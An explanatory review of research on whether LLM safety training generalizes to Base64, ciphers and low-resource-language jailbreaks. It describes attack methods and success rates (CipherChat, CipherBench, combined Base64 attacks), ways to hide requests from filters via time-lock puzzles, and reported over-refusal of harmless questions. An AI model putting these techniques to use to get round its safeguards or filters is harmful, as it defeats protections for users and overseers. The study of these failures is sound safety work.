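# Does safety training generalize to encoded, ciphered and low-resource-language jailbreaks?

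## Safety training, encodings and how jailbreak results are counted

A large language model generates text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picking one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and decline requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to give the help anyway. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified version P′ of a request P, which the model's developer has trained it to refuse, in order to get an on-topic response to P.

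Some jailbreaks keep a request's meaning and change only its written form, by encoding it in Base64, putting it through a cipher, or translating it into a language such as Zulu. Models can often still read the result, and some have answered requests in these forms that they refuse in plain English. Whether training done mostly in English should carry over to these forms is a question of generalization, which is how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it saw in training, called out-of-distribution inputs.

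### How developers train a chat model

Most developers keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data for every stage of training a family of open models. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled web text, academic PDFs and other sources. Nobody has to write this text specially for training, and a collection that large contains a little of almost everything, including encoded data and many languages.

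The developer then instruction-tunes the model by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on a smaller, chosen dataset) on example prompts with good answers. For the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, this stage used 2,268,468 prompts, most of them about mathematics, code and following precise instructions. About 4% of the prompts (89,642), drawn from three datasets, concern safety. The recipe also lists 98,597 multilingual prompts in a category separate from safety. A further stage trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, and 11,881 of its 200,000 prompts concern safety. The final stage, reinforcement learning, rewards good answers to roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and has no safety category.

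The proportion can be even smaller. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese whose fine-tuning mix includes two safety datasets, one multilingual (0.422% of the mix) and one in English (0.258%). Together they contain about 22 million tokens, compared with about 107 billion in the last phase of the model's pretraining.

Safety data is scarce partly because a person or another model must think up each harmful request, decide what a proper reply would be, and check the result. Adding more refusals can also make a model too cautious. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences, describes models that decline harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. Safety training therefore covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining. Wei and colleagues start from this difference in their hypothesis of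 mismatched generalization, which holds that a model's capabilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not reach.

### Four methods of safety training

Safety training is any training meant to make a model decline harmful requests, including training on human preferences between replies. Four methods recur in the experiments on encodings and languages.

Refusal training is the simplest form of safety training. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, without perturbing anything. The loss for each token of the refusal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, so the loss falls only when the refusal becomes more likely. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this loss with replies written by a stronger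 model.

Adversarial training perturbs the input. The developer, or a search program, looks for prompts that make the model comply and adds them to the training data with a safe reply as the target. It has the same objective as refusal training, but uses inputs chosen because the model failed on them. Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *MULBERE* that adversarial training often overfits to the jailbreaks in the training set and leaves the model vulnerable to others.

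Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, rather than the input text. In the targeted version that Dunca and colleagues used, an inner optimization adjusts the perturbation to make a harmful reply more likely, while the outer training adjusts the model to prefer a refusal despite the perturbation. They applied it at four layers of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, with 16 inner steps per epoch, and then fine-tuned on ordinary chat to keep the model usable. The perturbations are meant to stand in for many inputs that nobody thought to write down.

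Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt its internal representations of harmful content rather than to refuse. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares the representation r′ of the model in training with the representation r that a frozen copy of the original model forms on the same text. On harmful text the loss is max(0, cos(r, r′)), which reaches zero when the two representations are at right angles. This pushes the model out of the internal state from which it used to write harmful content. On harmless text the loss is the distance between r and r′, which keeps the model's representations close to the originals. The weighting shifts during training from the first loss alone to equal parts of both. The method targets harmful output rather than any particular way of requesting it, so Zou and colleagues call it attack-agnostic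 and, for models that already refuse well, remove the requests from the harmful training examples and keep only the answers. This argument assumes that harmful content produces similar internal states whatever form the request takes, which needs to be tested.

### Base64 and ROT13 on a harmless text

Base64 is a public standard for carrying arbitrary data through systems that accept only plain text. An encoder takes 24 bits at a time, splits them into four groups of six, and replaces each group with the matching character from a table of 64 (Josefsson, 2006, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*).

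Take the text "Hi!". Computers store these characters as the numbers 72, 105 and 33, or in eight bits each 01001000, 01101001 and 00100001. Written end to end and cut into sixes, the same 24 bits give:

| Six bits | 010010 | 000110 | 100100 | 100001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 18 | 6 | 36 | 33 |
| Character | S | G | k | h |

So "Hi!" becomes "SGkh". The six-bit groups straddle the boundaries between the original characters, which is why the output has no visible relation to the input. Adding a space in front shifts every bit, and " Hi!" becomes "IEhpIQ==", with equals signs padding the incomplete last group.

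ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z, so "Hi!" becomes "Uv!". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original text. Unlike Base64, ROT13 keeps spaces, punctuation and word lengths.

Base64 is an encoding, a fixed public way of rewriting text. ROT13 is a cipher, a rule that replaces or reorders letters or words, and its rule is also public. Neither hides anything from a reader who knows the rule. Josefsson warns that Base64 gives no computational confidentiality, and mentions people who exposed their passwords because they thought it did. An attacker can also invent a cipher and explain it in the prompt. Pretraining text may contain plenty of Base64, but it cannot contain a cipher invented afterwards, so a model could not have learned that cipher beforehand.

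### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers sort languages by how much text exists to train on, not by how many people speak them. Zhang and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, although it has well over 200 million speakers. The relevant measure is the amount of text in a particular model's training data, but developers seldom publish that figure, so studies rely on rough proxies or on one another's lists.

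Papers differ on which languages count as low-resource. Dunca and colleagues, who chose their nine languages from earlier literature, put English, Spanish and Mandarin in the high tier, Korean, Arabic and Greek in the medium tier, and Swahili, Amharic and Vietnamese in the low tier. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used puts Vietnamese in the high tier, alongside English, Chinese and Italian. An average for "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless the paper names the languages, and averages from different papers may not be comparable.

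### Unsafe, refused or unclear

Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, which Lin and colleagues define as the number of harmful requests for which the attack worked, divided by the number of requests in the test. Studies differ in what they count as working. Some search the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" and count any reply without one as a success, so gibberish counts as a jailbreak.

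Wei and colleagues labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, unsafe or unclear. A reply is a refusal if the model declines to engage with the harmful content. It is unsafe if the model does not decline and the reply is both harmful and on topic. All other replies are unclear. Their example of an unclear reply is an explanation of how to make a bath bomb in response to a question about making a bomb. They did not grade unsafe replies for accuracy or usefulness, so even a bad set of instructions counts as unsafe.

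Two separate quantities go into the resulting rate. Let u be the share of requests with a clear outcome, unsafe or refused, and let s be the share of those that the model answered unsafely. Then

attack success rate = u × s.

Suppose a tester sends 100 encoded harmful requests to each of two imaginary models.

| | Unsafe | Refused | Unclear | u | s | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
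| Model A | 9 | 1 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Model B | 27 | 63 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27% |

Model B refused 63 requests and model A refused one, yet B's attack success rate is three times as high. Model A looks safer because it produced nothing usable nine times out of ten. By attack success rate, the right measure of current danger, B is the more dangerous model. For judging whether safety training has generalized, s is more informative. If a later version of model A handled encoded text as well as B does and s stayed the same, A's attack success rate would be 81%.

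Published figures do not always allow this separation. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) labels replies as safe, unsafe or invalid but reports only the unsafe rate. Zhang and colleagues divide unsafe replies by all prompts, so invalid replies lower the rate. The categories also do not match exactly across papers. A harmless, on-topic reply counts as "unclear" under the rubric of Wei and colleagues but "safe" under the one Zhang and colleagues gave their judge.

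The unclear share is only a proxy for the share of requests that the model did not understand. A model may decode a request and then drift off topic, or give a harmless answer instead of refusing. The error can also run the other way, since a model may decline a strange-looking message without having decoded it, and that refusal adds to u. As a control, Wei and colleagues sent a harmless question, to which the answer is a unicorn, through each of their attacks. If a model cannot answer that question in Base64, its failure to answer a harmful request in Base64 is not evidence about its safety training. The control also reveals blanket refusals. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, declined even the harmless question when it came inside certain role-play prompts.

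### Automated judges

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most studies now use a judge to label them, either a classifier trained for the task or a general chat model with a rubric in its prompt. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured judges' precision (the share of replies flagged as harmful that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful replies that are flagged). A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three chat models had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

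The reported rate equals the true rate times recall divided by precision, so these differences affect it greatly. If the same figures held for a test in which 30% of replies were truly harmful, the reported rate would be 35% with the classifier, 21% to 24% with the chat model that had the best recall, and about 2% with the one that had the worst. Gao also found that adding harmless framing around a harmful text, without changing the text itself, flipped the chat models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time.

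Encoded and translated replies are also harder to score. Models make mistakes when writing Base64, and one dropped character shifts all the bits after it, so the decoded text may become unreadable partway through. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand for this reason. Developers train and check judges mainly on fluent text, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges perform near chance when the attack or the model under attack differs from those used to validate them. It names distorted output as one of the causes.

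The judge may also be inaccurate in languages other than English. Dunca and colleagues used the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Its makers had validated it only in English. On replies to harmless requests, it was right 76% of the time in English, 25% in Arabic, and 0% in Swahili and Amharic. The same classifier put the attack success rate of the original Llama 2 model at 4.7% in English and 0.5% in Swahili, but because it is so unreliable in Swahili, the lower figure is not evidence of safety.

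Translating replies into English before judging them can blur or drop the harmful detail. In preliminary tests for *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, GPT-4o judged replies more accurately without translation. As a check, native speakers then labelled 100 replies per language. Their agreement with one another was 0.86 in English and 0.70 in Bengali, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues had human reviewers check 300 of GPT-4o's verdicts. These reviewers judged 136 replies unsafe, compared with GPT-4o's 150. The gap is modest, but for low-resource languages the reviewers were reading Google's translations.

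Zhang and colleagues had both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same replies from Llama 3 8B. In English the two judges nearly agreed, finding 9 and 8 unsafe replies respectively and no invalid ones. In Swahili, GPT-4o labeled 88 replies safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid, while Claude labeled 111 safe, 133 unsafe and 71 invalid. The attack success rates are still close, at 41% and 42%, but the judges disagree about how many replies were safe and how many were invalid. If "safe" means refused, u is 0.70 using GPT-4o's labels and 0.77 using Claude's, and s is 0.59 and 0.55. In a language the judge knows poorly, the hardest distinction to make is between a refusal and a reply that makes no sense, and the unsafe rate alone doesn't show this disagreement.

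Few studies run such a comparison. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, found 650 computational linguistics papers that mention model judges. Of these, 33 use them in multilingual or low-resource work, and only four of the 33 deal with safety or toxicity. Most rely on a single judge, and the survey warns that judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages.

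## Explanations of why safety training reaches less far than capability

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for jailbreaks, mismatched generalization and competing objectives. Later researchers have proposed others specific to ciphers and low-resource languages. The explanations imply different remedies, so experiments on safety training can help decide between them.

### Mismatched generalization

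Wei and colleagues illustrate the argument with Base64, which a large model learns to read during pretraining. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to do what a prompt asks, and this carries over to prompts in Base64. Safety training probably contains nothing as unnatural as a Base64-encoded request, so refusal does not carry over. The model therefore follows harmful requests written in Base64.

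Wei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ciphers and translation, and to prompts that disguise nothing, such as requests for an unusual output format. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares safety training to security that engineers add to a finished system. For example, engineers developed the internet's routing protocol without security in mind, and it remains insecure. The paper argues that safety training added after pretraining leaves similar gaps.

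The evidence for this account was indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because they could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. They used the account to design attacks that worked. This makes it useful for finding failures, but other explanations could predict the same successes.

The argument also doesn't explain why instruction following should generalize and refusal should not, since developers teach both by fine-tuning. Part of the reason may be that safety prompts are a small share of the fine-tuning data. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) suggests another possibility. If a model has learned several behaviours for different conditions, training may change which one it expresses without altering the behaviours themselves. The paper's demonstrations are deliberately artificial, so they show only that this can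 happen.

Safe behaviour may also be inherently harder to generalize. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both groups learned the training tasks about equally well, but the agents with the safe teacher generalized considerably worse to new tasks. For a simple class of control problems, they also proved that the best safe behaviour can change more sharply from task to task than the best behaviour without safety requirements. Behaviour that changes sharply is harder to infer from examples. Their agents flew simulated drones and handled customer records, and nobody has proved the same result for refusing harmful requests.

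### Competing objectives

Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose an attacker makes a harmful request and asks the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. Training penalizes the model for refusing harmless instructions like this one, so it uses the phrase. In pretraining text, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the most likely continuation is an answer to the request. The attack can be written entirely in plain English, which safety training covers well.

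Wei and colleagues trace this failure to the training objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically maximizes

reward − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty keeps the model fluent, but it also makes some refusals expensive. Turning a refusal from a one-in-a-million reply into a near-certain one costs about 13.8β, which may exceed the reward for refusing. More data or a larger model leaves this trade-off in place. Wei and colleagues suggest that removing it may require building human values in from pretraining onwards.

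Many attacks exploit both failures. In the best-known Base64 jailbreak, both the request and the reply are in Base64, which worked much more often on GPT-4 than encoding only one of them. Wei and colleagues think the opening words of a plain-text reply help steer the model towards refusal, and that encoding the reply weakens this effect, much as an imposed opening does. The attack's success rate therefore overstates what an encoded request achieves alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) instead suggests that a model may resist each technique separately, while the combination takes the prompt beyond the reach of safety training. On that view, combining techniques itself exploits mismatched generalization.

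### Scale and safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not close the gap, because a larger model learns to read more forms of text and its refusals may not extend to them. GPT-4 could follow requests in Base64 and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, so only GPT-4 needed to refuse harmful ones. Wei and colleagues expected later models to learn ROT13 in the same way. Under their argument, scale may make the mismatch worse if developers do not extend safety training to the new abilities, but this does not imply that a stronger model must be less safe.

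Wei and colleagues also propose safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognize a harmful request written in it. Human reviewers have the same problem with text they cannot read unaided. Since new abilities can appear unpredictably, Wei and colleagues expect future models to need similarly sophisticated safeguards to cover every attack.

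Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, tried to prove this as a theorem. They imagine one model that cannot read Tamil and another that can but has incomplete safety training in it. A Tamil jailbreak could work on the second model, and the first could not detect it. From this they conclude that a weaker model can never detect all jailbreaks of a stronger one. Their proof, which they present as work in progress, mostly restates the assumption that the weaker model lacks some ability. They also overlook the crude defence of blocking everything the weaker model cannot read, though this would also block harmless Tamil.

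Even a guard that can decode messages as well as the model it protects may fail to judge them correctly. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ciphers explained in the prompt, and a guard built on the same model lowered the attack success rate by only 10 percentage points.

### Formal limits on filters

Several proofs address how well a separate filter on prompts or replies can protect a model. They are not about safety training, but they help make the idea of parity precise.

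*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour is permissible. Models can write programs, so no filter can always tell whether running a model's output would do something impermissible. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack.

Glukhov and colleagues therefore proved another result for replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible rewriting the user describes, that a forbidden text is still forbidden after rewriting if the recipient can reverse it, and that the filter has no information about which rewriting the user chose. For any reply, even a soup recipe, some reversible rule turns a forbidden text into exactly that reply. The filter cannot determine whether a reply is a forbidden text in disguise, so its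 only consistent policies are to permit every reply or none. In practice, they note, an attacker usually needs a rule that works without knowing the reply in advance. Ordinary ciphers do, but they produce strange-looking text that a filter can block.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model able to output any string, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many strings. The proof gives no minimum error rate, so those strings might make up a tiny share of real traffic, and an imperfect filter could still be useful.

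The result closest to parity, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of step-by-step computation to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when r raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by n, the product of two secret primes, p and q. The solver has to start with r and square the result t times in a row. Someone who knows p and q can find the answer more quickly by first replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

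With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, keeps the remainder, 4, and gets the answer 2⁴ = 16 at once. Anyone can factor 77, but with very large primes the shortcut stays secret.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that decrypting it requires the answer to a time-lock puzzle. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but a filter that runs significantly faster does not have time and cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. If time-lock puzzles exist, there are therefore models that no such filter can protect.

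Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in the proof is contrived, because they built it specifically with a routine for extracting and solving the puzzle. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that attackers can exploit the same difference in computing resources in unmodified commercial systems.

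Ball and colleagues prove a stronger result for filters on replies, which can fail even when they run for longer than the model if recognizing the harm in a reply takes more computation than any efficient filter has. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Their proofs do not show that training can supply that judgment. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) rules out perfect safety for a class of defences that rewrite prompts before the model sees them, but does not rule out training-time methods.

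### Computational overload

Huang and colleagues instead attribute the success of their cipher attacks to the model's limited computation. A model replying in a newly taught cipher must decode the request, work out an answer, encode that answer and judge whether the request is harmful. If the cipher is hard enough, they argue, translation leaves too little computation for the other tasks, including the safety judgment. As evidence, they report that scores on a general-knowledge test fell as the cipher became harder.

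They present this as a departure from mismatched generalization, which originally covered only inputs seen in pretraining and so excluded newly invented ciphers. The difference shrinks if mismatched generalization covers any input the model can handle, however it learned to do so. The model learns the cipher from the prompt, but it may still not refuse harmful requests written in it.

An explanation based on overload must also account for why the safety judgment fails before the ability to answer does. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines the two ideas and proposes a difficulty threshold past which an unfamiliar way of communicating bypasses safety training while the model can still help. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain why safety fails first.

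### Knowledge that refusal training does not elicit

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, argue that models already know enough from pretraining to recognize disguised harmful requests. Refusal training rewards a stock phrase, which a model can learn to produce from superficial features of the training prompts. It then has no reason to use what it knows. Wang and colleagues express the problem with a standard bound from machine learning:

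error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + d + λ.

Here d measures the distance between the model's internal representations of the training inputs and those of the new inputs, and λ is an error that training cannot remove. Refusal training reduces the training error but can leave d large. The proposed remedy is to train the model to reason about a request before replying.

Their main evidence is that attack success fell by 60% on average when they sampled up to 128 replies per request and looked for a safe one, instead of taking the model's single most likely reply. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model with only a 5% chance of refusing each request would refuse at least once in 128 attempts 99.9% of the time. An incoherent reply could also pass as safe. A better test would check whether the model refuses disguised harmful requests more often than harmless ones in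 the same disguise.

Work on low-resource languages offers some support. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that models' activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in languages where the models often fail to refuse. However, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports correlational evidence that prompts in such languages are only weakly connected to the representations that models use for safety in English.

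### Too little pretraining in rare languages

Safety training may work less well in low-resource languages because the model saw too little of them in pretraining. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) give this explanation for their results in *The Language Barrier*. They translated safety data into several languages and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. The harmful rate fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in low-resource ones. This rate excludes irrelevant replies, so it corresponds to s, the unsafe share of clear outcomes.

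One of their measurements suggests how this could happen. Reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce replies that a separate reward model scores highly. Their reward model picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. If a reward model can't distinguish refusals from harmful answers, its scores can't train the main model to refuse.

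Their direct test of the explanation is less convincing. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on multilingual data. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource languages (68.2% instead of 70.6%) and high-resource languages (55.0% instead of 57.4%), so the extra pretraining did not narrow the gap between them.

### Where the predictions differ

Several of the predictions below follow from the explanations without their proponents having stated them.

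| Explanation | Adding safety data | Making the cipher harder | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | Helps with the forms it covers, less with others | Matters only if the cipher also becomes less like the training data | Helps if the model restates the request in a familiar form |
| Computational overload | Helps little while translation uses up the computation | Raises s until replies become incoherent | Helps by giving the model more computation |
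| Unelicited knowledge | More stock refusals help little with new forms | No clear prediction | Helps even with forms absent from safety training |
| Too little pretraining | Helps little until the model knows the language better | Does not apply, but rarer languages should benefit less from safety data | Helps little if the model misreads the request |

An improvement from reasoning would fit three of the four explanations, so it would not distinguish between those three. Testing the model with an encoding that it reads easily but that is absent from safety training is more informative. Mismatched generalization predicts that the model will often answer harmful requests in that encoding, while overload predicts that it will mostly refuse them. Adding refusals in a difficult cipher to safety training also distinguishes these two explanations, as long as the training does not make the cipher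 easier for the model to read.

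## Tests of deployed models with encodings and ciphers

Anyone with access to a chat model can send it a harmful request in Base64 and read the reply. Most of the early evidence on mismatched generalization comes from researchers who did this with finished commercial models, without knowing how the developers had trained them.

### Base64 requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

Wei and colleagues' 2023 test used 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which records people's attempts to make a model misbehave. Examples like these had informed safety training, so only the form of the requests was new. They sent each request to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in 30 versions, one of them unchanged. Including a harmless control question, this produced 2,970 replies to label.

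Four of the versions separate the effect of an encoded request from that of an encoded reply:

| In Base64 | GPT-4 unsafe | GPT-4 refused | Claude v1.3 unsafe | Claude v1.3 refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Request only | 9% | 88% | 0% | 97% |
| Reply only | 6% | 94% | 3% | 94% |
| Request and reply | 34% | 66% | 38% | 56% |

Encoding only the request made little difference. GPT-4 answered three of the 32 encoded requests, compared with one in plain English, and Claude answered none. Encoding both the request and the reply led to 11 unsafe answers from GPT-4 and 12 from Claude, far more than the two changes produced separately.

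The model mostly still refused Base64 requests when it replied in English, but often failed to refuse when both the request and the reply were in Base64. These figures therefore don't show that safety training fails to generalize to Base64 altogether. However, some of the refusals may have been reactions to a strange-looking message that the model had not decoded, so it is uncertain whether safety training generalized even when the replies were in English.

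GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to only 16% of ROT13 requests, more because it read the cipher poorly than because it refused. Of its 32 replies, 20 were unclear. Five of the 12 clear replies were unsafe, or 42%, compared with 34% for the full Base64 attack. Twelve replies are too few to show which attack is stronger.

Results for Claude v1.3 are also early evidence on whether training against one kind of attack helps with others. Wei and colleagues cite signs that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. A popular role-play prompt that got unsafe answers from GPT-4 on 75% of requests got none from Claude. They write that every role-play attack on Claude failed, although their results list one that worked on 9% of requests. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one attack they tried on Claude succeeded. If Anthropic did train Claude against role play, the training worked against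 those attacks but left it vulnerable to Base64. Claude refused even a harmless question inside some role-play prompts, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format. That would not help against an encoding.

### CipherChat

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested whether models would hold an entire conversation in cipher. Their framework, CipherChat, tells the model it is a cipher expert, explains the cipher, and gives it three enciphered examples of harmful questions with unsafe answers. The real request follows in the same cipher, and a program decodes the reply. They used 199 requests in each of 11 areas of harm, in Chinese and English, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Human reviewers checked its judgments on the crime-related requests and found them 96.3% accurate on average.

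GPT-4 gave no unsafe replies to the crime-related requests in plain English. It gave many in Morse code, in a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter three places) and in ASCII (which writes each character as its computer code). Yuan and colleagues then varied the examples in the prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | Morse | Caesar | ASCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% |
| None | Few usable replies | Few usable replies | 6.5% |
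| Harmless | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% |

Unsafe examples in plain English produced a rate of only 1.0%. So in ASCII, neither the encoding nor the examples had much effect alone, and the 68.3% came from combining them. The Morse and Caesar figures are better evidence of a gap in safety training, because GPT-4 still answered a quarter or more of the requests without any unsafe examples in the prompt.

The SelfCipher condition used no actual cipher. The prompt tells the model to communicate in an unspecified "Cipher Code", but the examples and the request are in ordinary language. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 70.9% of the English requests. Yuan and colleagues suggest that language models have a "secret cipher" of their own. Role play is a simpler explanation, because the rate fell to 1.0% without the role instructions and to 3.0% without the unsafe examples. With real ciphers, the rate without the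 role instructions was still between 52.8% and 60.8%. SelfCipher's success is therefore weak evidence about whether encodings get past safety training.

Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, gave natural and relevant replies to 96% of the ASCII requests, and none were unsafe. Refusals could count as relevant, since GPT-4's replies in plain English scored 100% on this measure and none were unsafe. So a model could handle an encoding without giving unsafe replies, even when the prompt was full of unsafe examples. Yuan and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic had trained Claude 2 on such text.

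The researchers also tried an alphabet with randomly reassigned letters, which pretraining could not have covered. GPT-4 could not use it even after more than ten examples. They concluded that such ciphers work only if they appeared in the model's pretraining data, but later models could use ciphers that did not appear in theirs.

### CipherBench

In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured models' ability to read a cipher separately from their willingness to answer in it. In their benchmark, CipherBench, models decode 240 harmless sentences in ten ciphers. Five models decoded 36% of sentences in common ciphers such as Base64 and 22% in ciphers invented for the study. Replacing the words with random characters cut success by 79% on average, which suggests that the models partly guess a sentence from its context instead of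 applying the cipher's rule.

An attack can succeed even if the model only guesses what an encoded request means. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, correctly decoded only 8% of harmful requests in which the letters of each word were reversed, but it gave unsafe replies to 66% of all the requests. A model with a low decoding score may therefore still get the gist of a request.

The attack test used 50 harmful requests, each with an added sentence nudging the model to comply, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. Handa and colleagues presented an updated version at a workshop in 2025, with results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and its open model gpt-oss-20b. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of requests decoded, then the share answered unsafely. Word substitution replaces some words with unrelated ones and lists the replacements in the prompt. The last column gives the highest unsafe rate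 when a second cipher was added to word substitution.

| Model | Plain English, unsafe | Base64 | ROT13 | Word substitution | Two ciphers, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 78% / 44% | 0% / 28% | 82% / 54% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 86% / 46% | 0% / 2% | 92% / 66% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% / 10% | 98% / 24% | 98% / 40% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 56% / 36% | 62% / 48% | 100% / 26% | 72% |
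| GPT-5 | 0% | 66% / 0% | 80% / 0% | 58% / 0% | 8% |

GPT-4o's results are the most relevant to the explanations of mismatched generalization and computational overload. The model decoded Base64 and word substitution almost equally well but answered four times as many requests in word substitution as in Base64, so difficulty of decoding cannot account for the difference. Handa and colleagues infer that developers had added common encodings to safety training but could not have added ciphers that did not exist yet.

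Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, answered 48% of the requests in plain English when the prompt included the nudging sentence, so its 44% in Base64 does not show an extra gap from the encoding. The figures for gpt-oss-20b are too high because the judge often marked the model's reasoning as unsafe when it contained harmful advice.

GPT-5 gave no unsafe answers in any single cipher in the table, although it decoded most of the requests. Handa and colleagues also rewrote the 50 requests to be harmless while keeping the alarming words, for example asking how to neutralize a poison instead of how to use one. GPT-5 answered these properly in cipher. It was apparently judging what the requests meant, since a model that rejected all ciphers or reacted to certain words would have failed this test.

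### Changes that leave text readable

Safety training can also fail on text that people can still read. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 40% of requests with each word reversed and 24% of those in leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking numbers and symbols. GPT-5 gave no unsafe replies to either. Language games such as Pig Latin, which turns "hello" into "ellohay", alter text in a similar way. *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking* (Peng et al., 2024) concluded that what models learn about safety fails to generalize across linguistic formats. The people who write and check safety data could read many of these requests unaided, so an inability to read them does not fully explain the failures.

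### Attacks that combine techniques

Combining techniques can draw unsafe answers to requests that a model refuses when each technique is used alone. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests of Claude v1.3, dictating the opening of the answer worked on none of the 32 requests, banning typical refusal wording worked on five, and the full Base64 attack worked on 12. Using all three together produced 21 unsafe answers. The separate attacks succeeded on at most 17 different requests, so at least four requests succeeded only with the combination.

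The strongest combination of attacks tested, which added demands about style and content, got unsafe answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the requests and from Claude on 81%. On 317 further requests, unseen while the attacks were being designed, the rates were 93% and 87%.

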